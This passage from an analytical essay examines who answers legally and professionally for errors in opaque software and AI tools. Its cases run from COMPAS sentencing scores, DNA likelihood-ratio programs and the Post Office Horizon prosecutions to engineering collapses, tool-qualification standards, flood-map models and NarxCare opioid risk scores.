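A judge can act on the warning about the program's purpose by using the score only to choose a treatment programme. The warning about minority offenders is as vague as telling a doctor that a sepsis model may be inaccurate in some patients. The judge can ignore this warning and risk repeating the program's error, or lower a Black defendant's score by a guessed amount and possibly introduce an error of her own.

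More testing would make some of these warnings useful without revealing the method. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a high score reoffend in the national sample, but only 40 per cent do in a local study in Wisconsin. A judge who knows both figures can correct for the difference.

Testing of this kind does not help a defendant whose own score is wrong. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record, was refused parole in 2016 after COMPAS gave him a high risk score. He checked the inputs, the safeguard the Wisconsin court had relied on, and found that an official had wrongly answered a question about whether he had disciplinary problems. But because the weights were secret, he could not show the parole board how much the answer had raised his score.

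Warnings therefore seem a reasonable substitute for access only if they state the size of a known problem and the person affected can have the score recalculated. The warnings in *Loomis* did not state the size of the problem or offer a recalculation. The sentencing judge had little personal reason to demand more, because judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings and Loomis would have served any extra time.

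### Source code for DNA software

Defendants have had more success in getting access to DNA software. A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people, in amounts too small or too mixed for an analyst to separate. Programs such as TrueAllele, made by the company Cybergenetics, compare two explanations of the data by calculating a likelihood ratio:

*Likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the suspect contributed DNA ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person contributed it instead*

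A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed. It does not mean that the chance he did not is 1 in 1,000. If the other evidence pointed equally to 10,000 people, a ratio of 1,000 would raise the chance that he was the contributor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11.

Corey Pickett, whom New Jersey had charged with murder, asked for TrueAllele's source code so that his experts could look for mistakes. The prosecution replied that validation studies had already shown the program to be reliable. Such studies test the program on DNA mixtures whose contributors are known. They can show, for example, whether non-contributors get high likelihood ratios too often, since no more than about 1 in 1,000 of them should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. Cybergenetics, the program's developer, also argued that reading the roughly 170,000 lines of code would take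 eight and a half years. It had offered to let the defence inspect the code under supervision, but under an agreement that could have made the defence liable for $1 million if the code leaked.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of a DNA program's code under a protective order, which would limit who could see the code and what they could do with it. The court held that a judge could not determine whether the program correctly carried out the underlying science unless the defence had a chance to examine the code. In an earlier case, a federal judge gave a defence expert access to another DNA program, developed by New York City's medical examiner, and the expert found an undisclosed function that discarded some of the data.

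Other courts have accepted validation as sufficient. New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), although the defendant had not seen the code. Validation is good evidence for ordinary mixtures, but a programming error may affect only unusual samples that the studies did not include. The New Jersey approach is safer when someone could go to prison for life, and a protective order addresses most of the developer's legitimate concern about secrecy.

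The approach would need adapting for a neural network. A program like TrueAllele consists of instructions written by people, which an expert can compare with the published method. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned during training, so reading its code reveals little. The defence would learn more if it could run the model on test cases of its own choosing.

### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

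Pickett could challenge an expert who had used the software. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. It is less clear what happens if a party offers a model's output without an expert. For example, a police officer might run a face-recognition search and print the result while knowing nothing about how the program works.

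Proposed Rule 707 would apply the requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence. The committee that drafts the rules published it for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written responses, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. They also disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert.

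In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) included a new draft that applies only to AI. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges consider:

- whether the training data represent the relevant population
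- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the output
- whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system, for example through research licences
- whether the opposing party has been told enough about how and why the process works.

Under the note's approach, a court should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain. But the party offering the output could overcome this by calling an expert to show how developers trained the system and that its error rate is low. American banking regulators take a similar approach to vendor models. The note's approach would give developers a commercial reason to let outsiders test their products, because prosecutors and litigants would find untested ones harder to use in court.

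The draft may never take effect. The committee decided not to publish it for comment and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June the body above the committee sent the proposal back for further study. Any version is at least three years away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

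Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would close the gap differently. In a summary reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he writes that no rule currently squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. If a colleague had told the officer the same thing, the rule against hearsay would normally keep it out. Bellin would extend that rule, with its many exceptions, to statements by AI. The committee thinks hearsay is the wrong framework, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a model. Bellin's proposal would work well for the officer's testimony about ChatGPT, but for a carefully tested face-recognition program, validation and error rates matter more, and the draft Rule 707 addresses them directly.

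### The English presumption that computers work

English criminal courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that the computer had been working properly. Computer Weekly reports that the presumption replaced this requirement on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform.

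The Post Office benefited from the change almost immediately. In 1999, it had introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, into its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had supported the change in its response to the Law Commission, and the courts convicted more than 700 sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2015.

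In theory, a sub-postmaster only had to produce some evidence that Horizon was faulty, and the prosecution would then have to prove that it was working. But the evidence was in the records of the Post Office and Fujitsu. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for data about Horizon's errors before her trial in 2010 but did not get what she needed. A jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

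Restoring section 69 might not prevent another such scandal. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a store detective to testify that a shop's tills were working properly, although she had no technical expertise. If a Post Office manager had been allowed to say the same of Horizon, section 69 would have given Misra little protection. The Law Commission also had reason to worry that prosecutions would collapse because nobody could prove that a routine device was working. A better rule would require the prosecution to disclose error logs and known faults before it could rely on any presumption.

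Probable Futures, a research project on AI in policing, wants to go further and make developers and prosecutors responsible for proving that software is reliable. The ministry consulted on the presumption from January to April 2025. EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that any reform would cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captured or recorded. That distinction is hard to apply to Horizon, which recorded each sale and then calculated the balance that a branch should hold. The consultation's web page still listed no outcome in September 2026, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

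### Police who act on a wrong database entry

American police have a different kind of reliance defence. If officers find evidence through an unlawful search, the exclusionary rule may prevent prosecutors from using it at trial. The good-faith exception lets prosecutors use it if the officers reasonably believed the search was lawful.

In 2004 an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked a clerk whether there was a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring. The clerk called neighbouring Dale County, whose database showed an active one. Officers arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within about 15 minutes, Dale County staff realised that the warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier and that nobody had updated the database.

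The Supreme Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four in *Herring v. United States* (2009). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that deterring an isolated, negligent record-keeping error was not worth letting a guilty person go free. The result could be different if police recklessly maintained the database, knowingly made false entries, or relied on a system with widespread errors.

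Justice Ginsburg objected in dissent that the decision weakened the incentive to keep records accurate. She compared the police to employers, who supervise their staff more carefully if they are liable for the staff's negligence. Dale County's clerk might not care whether a prosecution in Coffee County succeeds, but the people who run police departments do, and they can pay for regular audits.

Her objection is strong because most database errors never reach a court. If a county has 5,000 warrants on file and 3 per cent are out of date, 150 people are at risk of wrongful arrest, but those carrying nothing illegal have no evidence to exclude. They could sue, but officers who reasonably relied on the database would usually be immune. A defendant who does get to court must show that the errors were widespread, and the police hold the records that could prove it. A department that never audits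 its database can therefore keep describing each error as isolated.

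## How do engineers answer for the output of design software?

American engineers who rely on faulty software have no protection comparable to that of American police, who can often use evidence they found by relying on a faulty database. *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), a one-sentence rule in the Florida Administrative Code, makes engineers responsible for the results of any software or hardware they use in their services. It has no exception for programs whose workings the engineer cannot see or that a client requires.

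The rule implements the state's power to discipline engineers for negligence, incompetence and misconduct, so it probably does not make an engineer guarantee every program she uses. But to answer a complaint, she would have to show that she chose, used and checked the program competently, because proving that the program was wrong is not enough.

### The seal and responsible charge

American states license engineers. A licensed engineer signs her final drawings, reports and calculations and stamps them with a seal bearing her name and licence number. She takes professional responsibility for any document she seals. Officials generally require sealed plans before they permit a large building.

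An engineer may seal only work over which she had "responsible charge". The Florida Administrative Code requires her either to make the engineering decisions that could affect public safety or to review and approve them before anyone carries them out. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers (FBPE) rules also require her to judge whether a recommendation is valid before including it in the work, and to consider the qualifications of whoever made it. In North Carolina, she needs full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, according to training slides from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026).

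These duties concern the design more than the software. If a closed program recommends a steel beam, the engineer can calculate the load, compare it with the beam's strength and explain why the beam is adequate. She does not need to know how the program searched the catalogue. Her position is harder if a program trained on thousands of building sites predicts that a tower will sink by 40 millimetres, and no simple calculation gives a reliable figure to check the prediction against.

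Florida has a more specific rule for delegated engineers, the specialists who design one part of a project, such as the roof trusses. Under the Florida Administrative Code, they may submit computer printouts instead of manual calculations only if the printouts include enough of the assumptions, inputs and outputs for someone to evaluate the results. The rule does not require engineers to submit the program's code, but a printout that only lists 60 trusses with the word "pass" beside each one would not qualify.

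### The profession's ethics opinions

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes advisory opinions on hypothetical cases, and its view of software has been fairly consistent since 1990. In NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, the board decided that engineers could seal plans made with computer-aided design if they checked and reviewed them "in some detail". The board had earlier taken a stricter position on a chief engineer who sealed his staff's plans without a detailed review. Read literally, that opinion required him to do all the work himself. The board softened that position because engineers did not practise that way, but it still warned them against adopting a computer's solution that they had neither prepared nor fully understood.

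NSPE's *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design* deals with a chemical engineer with no construction experience, who could not have done such a review. He bought a disc advertised as making highway design as easy as clicking a mouse, and began offering construction design services. The board found this unethical, since the disc could not give him the competence to judge its designs.

The board applied these principles to generative AI in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which the newsletter FL PE Matters (2025) announced that September. Engineer A was an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor, a trusted reviewer, had retired. Engineer A used one AI program to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and another, new to the market, to draft plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure.

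Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing its main facts with journal articles. The board approved of the checking but criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and leaving out technical citations. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required, and the board held that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge.

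The opinion says that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's work. It also repeats NSPE's definition of responsible charge, under which reviewing finished drawings is not enough if the engineer took no part in developing them. This requirement is hard to meet when software can produce a complete set of plans in one step. The board's answer is that the engineer should treat the program like an intern by setting the constraints, challenging its recommendations and making sure she understands the result. But unlike an intern, the program may not be able to provide a reliable explanation of why a valve is missing.

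The board was less clear about disclosure. It said in its discussion that AI shaped the documents enough to warrant telling the client, but it concluded that Engineer A had no obligation to do so unless the contract required it. An engineer who follows that conclusion may leave the client unaware of a reason to check the plans more closely.

Engineer A's firm might reasonably have replaced the retired reviewer. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), an ACEC Research Institute report for engineering firms, argues that they need to manage their organisational capability as well as the technology. NSPE's policy statement *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) would also extend responsibility to developers, arguing that people who design or oversee AI that directly affects public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. For now, the licence at risk belongs to the engineer who seals the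 plans.

### The Hartford roof

At 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center Coliseum in Connecticut collapsed under snow. Nobody was inside, but about 5,000 basketball fans had left a few hours earlier. The roof was a 91-by-110-metre grid of steel bars. Its design was unusual and cheaper, and its engineers had used computer analysis that was advanced for its time to confirm that it was safe.

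*Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) reviews the investigations. Lev Zetlin Associates, the engineers hired to find the cause, reported that the computer model had left out the smaller bars between the main ones and applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. An analysis that included the missing bars and loads would have shown that the structure was unstable.

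The worst mistake concerned bracing. A long, thin bar under compression can buckle sideways, and braces prevent this by holding it in place along its length. According to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*, the designer and the software used an unbraced length of 4.57 metres for the top bars. But the braces lay in the same plane as the bars and did not stop them from moving in the other direction, so in that direction the unbraced length was effectively 9.14 metres. Euler's formula gives the load at which a slender bar buckles:

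*Buckling load = π² × E × I ÷ L²*

E is the stiffness of the steel, I measures how well the bar's shape resists bending, and L is the length between braces. Because the formula divides by the square of L, doubling the length cuts the buckling load to a quarter. A bar that could carry 400 kilonewtons with the assumed bracing could carry only 100 with the real bracing. Investigators found some outer bars overloaded by 852 per cent, others by 213 per cent, and some interior bars by 72 per cent.

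An engineer who looked at the actual joints and worked through one top bar by hand could have found the problem. Hartford normally required an independent engineer to review projects of this size, but did not this time. Lev Zetlin Associates thought such a review would probably have exposed the faults.

There were warnings even without a review. When workers lifted the frame into position, it sagged twice as far as the computer had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected. A subcontractor then had to cut and rebuild supports because the outside panels would not fit the sagging frame. These were red flags in the legal sense, and anyone could detect them with simple measurements.

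Other investigators disagreed about how the collapse began. One firm thought the bars had twisted before they buckled, and a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld on the scoreboard. The parties settled after six years, so no court decided how far the designers could rely on their analysis. Reading the program's code would have helped the designers little, because the program could calculate perfectly and still give the wrong answer if the actual roof differed from the model.

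### The Sleipner A platform

On 23 August 1991, crews were lowering the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, into a fjord before fitting its deck. A wall gave way, and water rushed in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank and imploded, but nobody died. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

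The wall was part of a tricell, one of the small triangular spaces between the base's large round cells. Seawater filled the tricells and pressed outwards on their walls. The designers had used finite element analysis, in which a program divides a structure into small pieces and estimates the forces in each. If the pieces are too large or badly shaped, the estimate can be far off even if the program has no bugs.

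NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) reports that the analysis in this case underestimated the shear force by about 45 per cent in the area that failed. Shear is the force that tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. An excerpt from a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, puts the figure at 47 per cent.

NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, shows that a short hand calculation gives the right shear force. The wall resembles a beam held at both ends with an even load, so each end carries half:

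*Shear force at each end = pressure × length of wall ÷ 2*

The wall failed at a depth of 65 metres, where the water pressure is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. In NAFEMS's simplified version, the wall is 5 metres long, so the water pushes on it with about 3,250 kilonewtons for each metre of height. Each end carries half of that, about 1,625 kilonewtons, and an estimate 45 per cent too low would be about 900. NAFEMS concludes that the original engineers apparently did not make this check.

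The hand calculation would have exposed only one of two errors. The designers also overestimated the wall's strength, using a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code that predicted failure at 120 metres of water. The wall needed to survive 105 metres to have the intended safety margin, and it failed at 65. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the builders had extended its stirrups, thin steel bars that resist shear, a little higher.

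The engineers did check the design by hand, but mainly at the places the software identified as critical. Because the software underestimated the force on the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, it did not identify them as critical. The project's formal quality checks missed them too. Human review gives much less protection if reviewers use the program they are reviewing to choose what to check.

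Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, disputes that the design team made a fundamental error. Wackers argues that no fixed rules told the team exactly how to do the analysis, and that its design had passed certified quality checks and external reviews. That would be a reasonable defence against a claim of carelessness, particularly since the strength formula came from an official code. It is less convincing as an account of the engineering, because simple statics contradicted the computer's figure, whatever the usual procedure was. The parties settled the liability dispute in 1997.

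After the Sleipner accident, engineers designed the whole replacement structure by hand, using methods from before the computer era, because finding every flaw in the software would have taken too long. They had built most of it by the time new computer results arrived, and it was joined to its deck in 1993. In *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, Ivar (1997) called for better teaching of structural mechanics and for commercial programs to warn users automatically about the risk of errors.

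### When may an engineer stop checking a tool?

Aviation and car engineers follow written rules for deciding when they can rely on a tool without checking everything it produces. In this process, called tool qualification, they gather evidence that a particular version of the tool is reliable enough for a particular use.

In aviation the main standard is DO-178C, which American and European regulators accept as a way to show that airborne software is safe. A company must qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step the standard requires and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. For example, engineers who use a program to turn diagrams of an autopilot's logic into code must qualify it only if they trust it enough to skip some of the review and testing they would give a colleague's code.

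How much evidence engineers need depends on what the tool could do wrong. A code generator that could put an error into software whose failure might crash the aircraft must meet the most demanding tool qualification level, TQL-1. A tool that only checks code can miss an error but cannot insert one, so it usually needs only TQL-5, unless engineers also use its results to justify skipping other steps.

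Car manufacturers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of a vehicle's electronics. The team using a tool rates its tool impact (TI), meaning whether a malfunction could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. The team also rates tool error detection (TD), its confidence that it would prevent or catch the malfunction. Together the ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL):

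| | High confidence of preventing or catching the error (TD1) | Medium confidence (TD2) | Anything less (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No possible effect on safety (TI1)** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **Possible effect on safety (TI2)** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is slightly misleading, since TCL3 marks the tools that need the most evidence. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At the other two levels, the team can qualify a tool using its track record, an assessment of how the developer built it, validation tests, or proof that the developer followed a safety standard. ISO 26262 favours the last two for the most dangerous functions.

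For example, a team building power steering might use a compiler, a program that translates the engineers' code into instructions for a chip. A faulty compiler could add an error during translation, so its impact is TI2. The team tests most of the translated software on the real chip but not some rarely used functions, and rates its chance of catching an error as medium. Together, these ratings put the compiler at TCL2. The team could qualify it by running thousands of small programs with known results, using the same compiler version and settings as on the project. The team has to reconsider that evidence before switching to an updated version.

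Suppose an engineer asks a language model to write the function that limits the force of the steering motor. The impact is again TI2. If the engineer only glances at the code before adding it to the project, the detection rating is TD3, which puts the model at TCL3. Qualifying the model would be very difficult. Its track record may come from an earlier version, its developer is unlikely to have followed a car safety standard, and testing it on one request gives little evidence of how it will handle the next.

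The team could instead have a second engineer compare every line with the written requirements, analyse the code with separate tools and test every branch on the real chip. Those checks might justify TD1, which would put the language model at TCL1. The model would then need no qualification, even though nobody can inspect it, because the team would not have to trust it. However, the checking may use up much of the time the model saved.

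The checks also have to be independent. If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, and it misread a limit of 5 newton-metres as 50, both may contain the wrong limit, and the tests would then pass. The Sleipner engineers had a similar problem when they relied on the software to determine where to check its output.

Following either standard would give a manufacturer good evidence of reasonable care, though not a legal defence in itself. Rating a language model TD1 after a quick glance would create evidence against the manufacturer.

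### Official programs and the flood-map rule

For some work, engineers have to use an official program or choose one from an approved list. For example, applications for many American air-pollution permits must include an estimate of how the pollution will spread. The Environmental Protection Agency's preferred program for distances up to 50 kilometres is AERMOD, and applicants need approval to use an alternative. The agency publishes AERMOD's code, so applicants can at least examine it.

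The rules for flood maps go further by making openness a condition of approval. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes maps that affect where Americans can build and whether they must buy flood insurance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Mapping of Special Hazard Areas*, as it stood in July 2026, a program used to support a map revision must meet three conditions in section 65.6(a)(6):

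- A government agency responsible for flood control or for regulating land that floods must have reviewed and accepted it.
- It must be well documented, including its source code and user's manuals.
- It must be available to FEMA and to everyone the resulting maps affect, now or in future.

If no federal agency already offers the program, FEMA must receive the code and manuals free of charge, along with the owner's permission to pass them on to affected parties. A developer that keeps its code secret therefore cannot sell its program for this purpose. FEMA has published lists of programs that meet the conditions, and its archived page *Numerical Models Meeting the Minimum Requirement of the NFIP* separates those accepted nationally from those accepted only locally.

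The engineer often has little choice even within the list. To revise existing flood levels, she must normally use the program used to produce the current map. The exceptions are when she is proposing a different method or can show that the original model is unavailable or unsuitable. She must also submit the input and output data.

Suppose a flood map puts the level of a 100-year flood, one with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, at 30 feet beside a house that stands at 29.4 feet. The owner's engineer discovers that the original analysis used the wrong width for a bridge. She corrects the width, runs the same program and gets 29.1 feet. FEMA, or a neighbour who disagrees, can repeat her calculation and check that the bridge accounts for the difference. Defendants who wanted to challenge COMPAS could not repeat its calculations in this way.

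An engineer or surveyor must certify the analysis. Under the regulations, this certification is a statement that she performed the analysis correctly and in accordance with sound engineering practice, not a guarantee. It is sensible for an agency to review the program and for the engineer to answer for how she used it. But the regulations do not expressly excuse her if the approved program contains an error, and a competent engineer should still question a result that puts the river above a bridge it has never reached.

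### Models that change or vary

All of these rules work best if the program an engineer uses today is the one somebody tested. A conventional program normally gives the same answer to the same inputs until someone installs a new version. The developer of an online AI model may replace it without telling the engineer, and a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may produce a correct function one day and a faulty one the next. One successful test therefore proves little, and engineers need many tests to show that failures are rare.

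Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty if the model only helps to produce a design. A saved drawing or piece of code stays the same even if the model changes, and they can check it. They cannot do this if the model operates the finished system, for instance by deciding when to open a dam's gates.

The flood-map rule has a different weakness. It refers to source code and manuals, and a developer might argue that a neural network's learned weights are not source code. FEMA could still demand the weights under another provision, which entitles it to all the information it needs to evaluate a request. That provision does not entitle the homeowner to the same information.

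Standards bodies have begun to address AI, but mostly AI inside the product. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, covers confidence in the software that engineers use to train and build the vehicles' AI models. A language model that writes ordinary steering code is still subject to the general rules for software tools in ISO 26262. During 2025, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission were drafting TS 22440, which would set requirements for AI in safety systems across industries.

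In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and took comments until February 2026. The agency's approach relies on evidence about the training data, the training process and the model's performance, because engineers cannot trace each learned number to a written requirement as they can a line of code. Its earlier guidance covered only models that stop learning before they enter service. That restriction lets engineers test a fixed version, but the guidance provided no method for approving a model that keeps learning from an airline's flights.

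## Who is responsible when use of the tool was compulsory?

Engineers who revise a flood map must normally use the official program, but they can read its code and repeat its calculations. Many other professionals must use tools they are not allowed to inspect. They have a good defence if they are accused of choosing a source carelessly, because they did not choose it. Their defence is weaker if they are accused of misusing the output, since most mandates only require them to consult a tool.

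### Opioid risk scores in prescription databases

American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids, sedatives and other controlled drugs. *Dosing Discrimination*, a California Law Review article, reports that most states require prescribers to check a patient's record before prescribing such a drug. The circumstances in which they must check vary widely, according to PDAPS's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Laws*, a dataset covering 2014 to 2019. Under the Indiana Code, all practitioners have had this duty since January 2021, but they need not check a patient with a pain management contract more than once every 90 days.

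Prescribers in more than 20 states may also see scores from NarxCare, Bamboo Health's program for analysing these records, according to the company's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*. One is the Overdose Risk Score, which runs from 000 to 999. The company's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2024) lists nine inputs to the original version, all from the prescription database. The patient's total opioid dose over the past year has the most weight, at about 25 to 30 per cent, and other inputs include the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies she has used. The dose includes medicines that treat opioid addiction, so starting treatment can raise her score.

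Indiana's law requires a practitioner to consult the database for information about the patient, but it sets no score above which she must refuse a prescription. Bamboo Health, the developer, warns clinicians not to give or refuse medication on the basis of a score alone. A doctor who turns a patient away solely because of a score of 650 therefore cannot blame the mandate, and she has also ignored the developer's instructions.

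In practice, prescribers may feel they have to obey the score. *Paths Forward for Clinicians* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023) describes scores that appear beside a patient's height, weight and allergies, and clinicians who fear criminal liability. The Drug Enforcement Administration uses the databases to look for doctors who prescribe too much. Convicting doctors became harder in 2022, when the Supreme Court held in *Ruan v. United States* that prosecutors must prove a doctor knew or intended that her prescriptions were unauthorised. But an investigation alone can ruin a practice. Investigators can find the record of a doctor who prescribed despite a high score, but the injury to a patient left in pain by a refusal is hard to prove.

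### How accurate is the score?

Bamboo Health trained the original score on more than 5,000 people who had died of unintentional overdoses and 500,000 patients who had not, all from one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016. It reported that the score flagged 57 per cent of those who died and wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the others. It put the score's precision, the share of flagged patients who died, at 75 per cent.

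A doctor could easily misread the precision figure of 75 per cent. Precision depends on how common the outcome is, and the other two figures would give 75 per cent if half the patients in the test had died. In the training data, only about 1 in 100 had. At that rate, among 10,000 patients, the score would flag 57 of the 100 who died and 1,881 of the 9,900 who survived, a precision of about 3 per cent.

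Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to reconstruct the score from the published list of inputs. They trained several kinds of model on California's prescription database for 2010 to 2023 and on a large set of American health insurance claims for 2006 to 2022. Their models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with the published 0.75, even after they added data such as neighbourhood income and education.

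This does not prove the score is wrong, because the reconstructed models predicted different outcomes. Bamboo Health used overdose deaths. The California data did not include overdoses or diagnoses, so Wang and colleagues used the start of drug treatment for opioid addiction, which applied to about 1 per cent of patients. In the insurance claims they used diagnoses of opioid-related harm, with about one affected patient for every eight unaffected. A model that flagged 57 per cent of affected patients and 19 per cent of the rest would have a precision of about 3 per cent in the first dataset and 27 per cent in the second. The rarity of the outcomes could therefore explain most of the gap. The researchers do not claim that NarxCare's outputs are incorrect, and suggest undisclosed inputs or data processing may have contributed to its published results.

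Epic's rival opioid score has the same difficulty with rare outcomes. Anson reports in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* that the score classed 2,665 patients as high risk, but only 185 of them (about 7 per cent) had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid addiction within a year.

Bamboo Health's second test is more troubling than the reconstruction. In data from another state for 2017 to 2023, with about 400 deaths, the score flagged 63 per cent of those who died and 59 per cent of those who did not, so a flag gave doctors almost no information about a patient's risk. The odds of dying were still about 4.4 times as high for patients who scored 500 or more as for those who scored below 200. Bamboo Health points to the small sample, to illegal opioids that the databases do not record, and to the wider use of addiction medicines. It also says a newer version performs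 better.

In response to criticism, Bamboo Health says that the score does not predict whether anyone will overdose, that the clinician makes the decision, and that clients receive the inputs and their weights. It also denies using criminal records or histories of sexual assault, which *Dosing Discrimination* had alleged. The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with the company's technical document, where it calls the score an indicator of "the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death". Disclosing the inputs helps somewhat, because a doctor who knows them can see why a cancer patient with several specialists might score high. But the company's clients are mostly states, pharmacies and health systems, and a prescriber may never have seen the document. The FDA rejected a 2023 petition against NarxCare on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the software meets its criteria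 for exemption.

### Immunity for using the database

Several states protect prescribers who use these databases, but the wording varies:

- The Indiana Code makes a practitioner who checks the database "immune from civil liability for an injury, death, or loss to a person". The harm must be "solely due to" her seeking the information and "in good faith using the information" to treat the patient.
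- The Washington State Legislature's law, which dates from 2007, made a practitioner acting in good faith "immune from any civil, criminal, or administrative liability" as it stood after amendments in 2015. The clause covered "requesting, receiving, or using information from the program". Washington State Legislature's *Confidentiality and exemption from disclosure of prescription monitoring program information*, a later version, still has "Immunity when acting in good faith" in its heading.

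Washington's clause would help a doctor before a licensing board, whereas Indiana's covers only civil claims. Citizen Portal reports that the Indiana bill also denies immunity to a practitioner who negligently misuses the information, so a patient who can prove negligence may still be able to sue, much as she could without the clause.

Neither clause mentions risk scores. Indiana's programme hosts the *NarxCare User Manual v2.0*, so a prescriber there could argue that the score is part of what she had to consult. A court might accept that argument under Washington's phrase "information from the program". But Indiana's clause refers to "available data on a patient", and a patient's lawyer could reply that a score is a company's conclusion from the data. The prescriber is safer if her notes show that she read the prescriptions themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid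 Use Disorder Care*, Zack and Skryabin (2026) recommend displaying the underlying prescriptions with every score and prohibiting refusals based on a threshold.

These clauses protect the prescriber without giving the patient a claim against the state or the developer. If a hidden flaw in the score causes the harm, the patient may be unable to recover damages from anyone.

### Employers who must use E-Verify

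Employers who use E-Verify have immunity for "any action taken in good faith reliance on information provided through the confirmation ...". An employer's duties are much more definite than a prescriber's. If the system cannot confirm a new worker, the employer must tell her and may not dismiss her while she disputes the result. If the result becomes final and the employer keeps her on, the law presumes that the employer knowingly employed an unauthorised worker. An employer that has to run the check therefore has little choice but to act on the final result.

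Westat, a research company that evaluated E-Verify for the government, estimated in 2009 that the system had wrongly cleared about 54 per cent of the unauthorised workers whom employers checked, largely because those workers used other people's identities. An employer could not have discovered this by studying E-Verify, so there is a good case for protecting employers that used it honestly. The protection should end if a manager knows that a worker is using someone else's papers.

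A worker whom E-Verify wrongly rejects can take her documents to the agency that holds the faulty record. A patient can ask her state to correct a prescription record, but she has no comparable way to challenge how NarxCare weighs a correct one. Immunity is easier to justify for the employer, because the law specifies how to handle an E-Verify result and gives the worker a chance to dispute that result before the employer acts on it.

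### Failed electronic tax filing

American tax preparers who expect to file more than ten individual returns a year must generally file them electronically. In *Boyle* (1985), the court held that taxpayers cannot delegate responsibility for meeting deadlines. Taxpayers have argued that this rule should not apply when a filing fails inside software they never see.

The courts have mostly disagreed. In *Intress v. United States* (2019), a tax preparer completed a request for more time but did not press the button to send it, and a federal court in Tennessee upheld the penalty. In *Lee v. United States* (2023), a surgeon authorised his accountant to file three years' returns. The accountant never successfully filed them and did not tell him. The federal appeals court in Atlanta applied *Boyle* and upheld penalties of more than $70,000.

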